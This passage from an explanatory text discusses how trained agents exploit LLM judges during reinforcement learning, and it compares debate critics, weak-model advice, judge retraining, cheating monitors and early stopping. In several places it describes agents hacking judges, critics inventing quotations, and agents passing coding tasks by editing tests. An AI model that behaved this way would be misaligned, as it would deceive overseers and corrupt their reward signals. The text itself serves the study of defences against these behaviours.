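A dishonest critic is a limited problem for the trained agent. The developer keeps only the agent's first answer and discards the rest of the debate, so the critic's claims matter only through their effect on the reward.

Letting the agent reply to the critic helped the weakened judge from the earlier experiment but not the normal judge. With the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and accused the agent of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed it. The agent's reply made the verdicts more reliable and raised accuracy almost to the level the normal judge had reached with one objection.

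Debate training is also slower because half of each batch trains the critic, and Kenton and colleagues had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable. Two simpler ideas failed. When the judge picked the better of two solutions, the agent hacked it faster than before. Pairwise comparison had helped Rosu and Wang's auditing agents, so its effect seems to depend on the task. When the agent had to write its solution in short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster.

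In concurrent work that Kenton and colleagues discuss, Wells and colleagues (2026) got a less reassuring result from a similar design. Their agent also became more accurate at maths, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and judge hacking grew worse during training. A judge that believes false objections rejects many correct solutions, but the agent still learns as long as the judge rejects wrong solutions more often. Kenton and colleagues think the models' initial abilities explain part of the difference. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems, so they limited its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. The Gemini model still had to learn both to solve the problems and to criticize solutions.

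Whether a critic helps depends on the models. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models without training any of them. The stronger model in each pair proposed and defended an answer, and the weaker one judged it, with or without objections from a critic that also used the stronger model. The tasks were competitive programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require inferring a rule from coloured grids. The last column gives the change in macro-F1, which weights the judge's performance on right and wrong answers equally, so a judge that accepts every answer scores low.

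| Task | Stronger model (solves) | Judge (solves) | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 |

The gains in the first, fourth and fifth rows came mainly from a drop of 7 to 10 points in false acceptances, while false rejections hardly changed. With simpler instructions, the gain in the first row was 7.3. In the other two pairs, the change is not distinguishable from zero. According to Elasky and colleagues, two conditions separate the pairs that benefited from those that didn't: the critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what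 the critic says instead of taking its word. In the two pairs without a benefit, the judges did much less checking of their own once a critic had commented. The difference in solving ability doesn't separate the two groups.

Five pairs are too few to make this more than a plausible hypothesis, but a trainer can test both conditions with little effort before training. That test covers only a critic that has not yet learned to win, though. Kenton and colleagues' critic became less candid as training went on, so a judge that checks a polite objection may still accept a forceful one unchecked. Some older evidence suggests that training the debaters helps the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that a judge was 4 points more accurate when it read debates between trained debaters than when it read their earlier debates. Training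 a single advocate with no opponent brought no such improvement.

### A smaller job for the weak model

Another approach is to ask the weak model for advice instead of a verdict. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) ask it only for a direction in which to revise, such as "check the boundary case". The strong model can ignore poor advice, whereas a wrong verdict changes the reward even if the agent knows the verdict is wrong.

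The first experiment involved no training. The strong model answered, the weak model commented, and the strong model revised its answer. With comments from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, an 8-billion-parameter one improved from 71.7% to 75.0% on 60 competition maths problems, a gain of two problems. The commenter itself solved only 40.0%. On IFEval, which tests how well models follow precise instructions, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 improved from 61.6% to 72.1%.

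Some of this improvement probably comes from having a second try. On IFEval, Jin and colleagues also picked out comments that had turned a right answer into a wrong one and reused them on Phi-4's other answers. Over 16 attempts, Phi-4 succeeded at least once on 88.0% of tasks with these bad comments, 90.8% with ordinary ones, and 77.8% without revising. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, revising with bad comments was no better than not revising (83.3% against 83.8%), so the quality of the advice matters more there.

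To make the improvement permanent, the researchers train the strong model to answer as if it had already read the advice. In each round, the model writes eight answers to a question, and the weak model comments on each. The strong model revises, and a filter keeps a comment only if the revised answer is correct and the comment is relevant. Training then minimizes, at each word of the original answer,

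KL(π(· | question) ‖ π(· | question, comment))

The second distribution is the strong model's own prediction when it can see the comment, so the strong model imitates its own better-informed predictions rather than the weak model.

| Strong model | Weak critic | Test | Before | Best | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | Phi-4-mini 3.8B | IFEval | 61.6% | 68.7% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 1.7B | 121 GPQA science questions | 38.2% | 42.7% | 39.3% |

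The instruction-following gain lasted, but most of the science gain disappeared in later rounds. The main obstacle to replacing a judge with this method is that its filter requires knowing whether the revised answer is correct. A trainer with that information could use it directly as a verifiable reward. The method shows that a stronger model can learn something from a weak model's advice. Without ground truth, however, some judge would have to decide which advice to keep, and the agent could learn that judge's mistakes.

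### A judge that is updated

A frozen judge falls behind as the agent changes, so an obvious remedy is to retrain it. Every few hundred updates, the trainer samples the agent's current attempts, obtains reliable labels for them, fine-tunes the judge on a mix of new and older labels, and resumes training the agent.

The new labels can't come from the judge itself, because retraining on them would only reinforce its existing judgments. They can come from people, from checks that are too slow or expensive to run on every attempt, or from a stronger model. WebRL trained its judge on labels from a benchmark's rules, and OpenWebRL distilled its judge from GPT-4.1, though both judges stayed frozen after training. A judge trained on a stronger model's labels also learns that model's mistakes. If correct labels were available for every attempt, the judge would be unnecessary, so retraining makes most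 sense when a trainer can label hundreds of attempts but not tens of thousands.

Those labels are best used on attempts that the judge accepted, because these contain the harmful mistakes. In the three-kinds example, 100 accepted attempts contain about 5 convincing failures at the start, 7 at k = 2 and 13 at k = 6, when true success peaks. Recent attempts are therefore better to train on than old ones, but the mistake becomes easy to learn from only as it starts to do damage.

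In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly trained judges go out of date. They divided nine models into a weak group, which solved 17 to 26% of a set of olympiad-style maths problems, and a strong group, which solved 42 to 50%. They trained three judge models, each in three ways, to pick the correct one of two answers written by a single model, using labels based on reference answers.

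In all nine cases, judges trained on the weak group's answers were less accurate on the strong group's answers than on the weak group's, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Training new judges on the strong group's answers raised accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The second comparison is more useful because part of the drop in the first may occur because strong models' errors are harder for any judge to detect.

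Retraining a judge from scratch is often unnecessary. When Singh and colleagues continued training the old judges on new answers, two of the three came within a point of a judge trained only on the new ones. Judges trained on the strong group's answers also stayed within about 3 points of the old judges on the weak group's answers, which matters if an agent returns to an old trick. Most judges did worse on questions they hadn't seen in training, in one case by 10.2 points, so it probably helps to label attempts at the same tasks the agent is practising.

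None of the models in this study was optimized for these judges' approval. Training moves an agent toward whatever the current judge overrates, so it may make a judge outdated faster than a new generation of models would. Retraining the judge also changes the reward, and the agent may then learn to exploit a different mistake. Kenton and colleagues expect debate to hold up better than updating the judge as agents become more capable, because the judge gets help from a critic as capable as the agent, but they didn't compare the two methods.

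### Penalizing or discarding flagged attempts

A trainer may also have a monitor that looks for a particular kind of cheating, such as editing the tests. The trainer can discard a flagged attempt, so that it doesn't affect the update, or keep it and lower its reward.

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a coding task. Two solve it honestly, two pass by editing the tests, and four fail. The monitor catches one of the two cheating attempts. The table shows the resulting advantages.

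| Attempt | No monitor | Flagged attempt discarded | Flagged attempt scored 0 | Flagged attempt scored −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest success | +1.00 | +1.15 | +1.29 | +1.13 |
| Cheating, missed | +1.00 | +1.15 | +1.29 | +1.13 |
| Cheating, caught | +1.00 | none | −0.77 | −1.89 |
| Cheating, average of the two | +1.00 | +0.58 | +0.26 | −0.38 |
| Failure | −1.00 | −0.87 | −0.77 | −0.38 |

Discarding slows the spread of cheating but doesn't reverse it, because the missed attempt still earns a positive advantage and nothing counts against the other. Scoring the caught attempt 0 isn't enough here either. If the monitor catches a share c of cheating attempts and scores them −m, their average reward is

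(1 − c) − c m

and cheating becomes less common only if this is below the average reward of the whole group. The less the monitor catches, the larger the penalty has to be.

When the monitor flags an honest solution, however, discarding it does less harm than penalizing it. Discarding wastes one good example, while a penalty teaches the agent to avoid whatever it did there. Penalties will therefore probably suppress cheating more reliably, but reduce the agent's ability more when the monitor is inaccurate. Discarding also leaves a gap if the monitor flags only attempts that both cheat and fail the task. An agent that edits the tests and also solves the problem then keeps its full reward, and the habit of editing tests can spread. The Qwen team chose penalties for their monitor.

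### Stopping in time

All of the single-judge runs whose success rate rose and then fell would have ended well if they had been stopped at the peak. But finding the peak requires the true success rate at each checkpoint, which the trainer doesn't have when a judge provides the reward. Kenton and colleagues consider the main practical advantage of debate to be that a run that stays near its peak doesn't depend on when the trainer stops it, though they needed the answer key to show that it stayed there.

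Labelling a small sample of attempts at each checkpoint would reveal a collapse in the agent's success rate but be too imprecise to show when it peaks. If the agent succeeds on about 70% of tasks, two independent samples of 200 labelled attempts can differ by 9 points through chance alone. Using the same tasks at every checkpoint makes the comparison more precise, but Li estimated that detecting a 5-point change still takes several hundred labelled tasks.

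In the three-kinds example, true success peaks when the average reward reaches the judge's acceptance rate for correct work, which suggests a warning sign that is easier to check. A trainer can estimate that rate from attempts known to be correct, without finding any of the agent's failures, and investigate when the reward approaches it. A change in the judge's behaviour, such as the shrinking explanations in the Gemini run without a critic, is another reason to investigate.

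Training doesn't have to stop at exactly the right point. In the example, true success stays above 80% from about k = 4 to k = 10, so stopping somewhat early or late loses only a few points.
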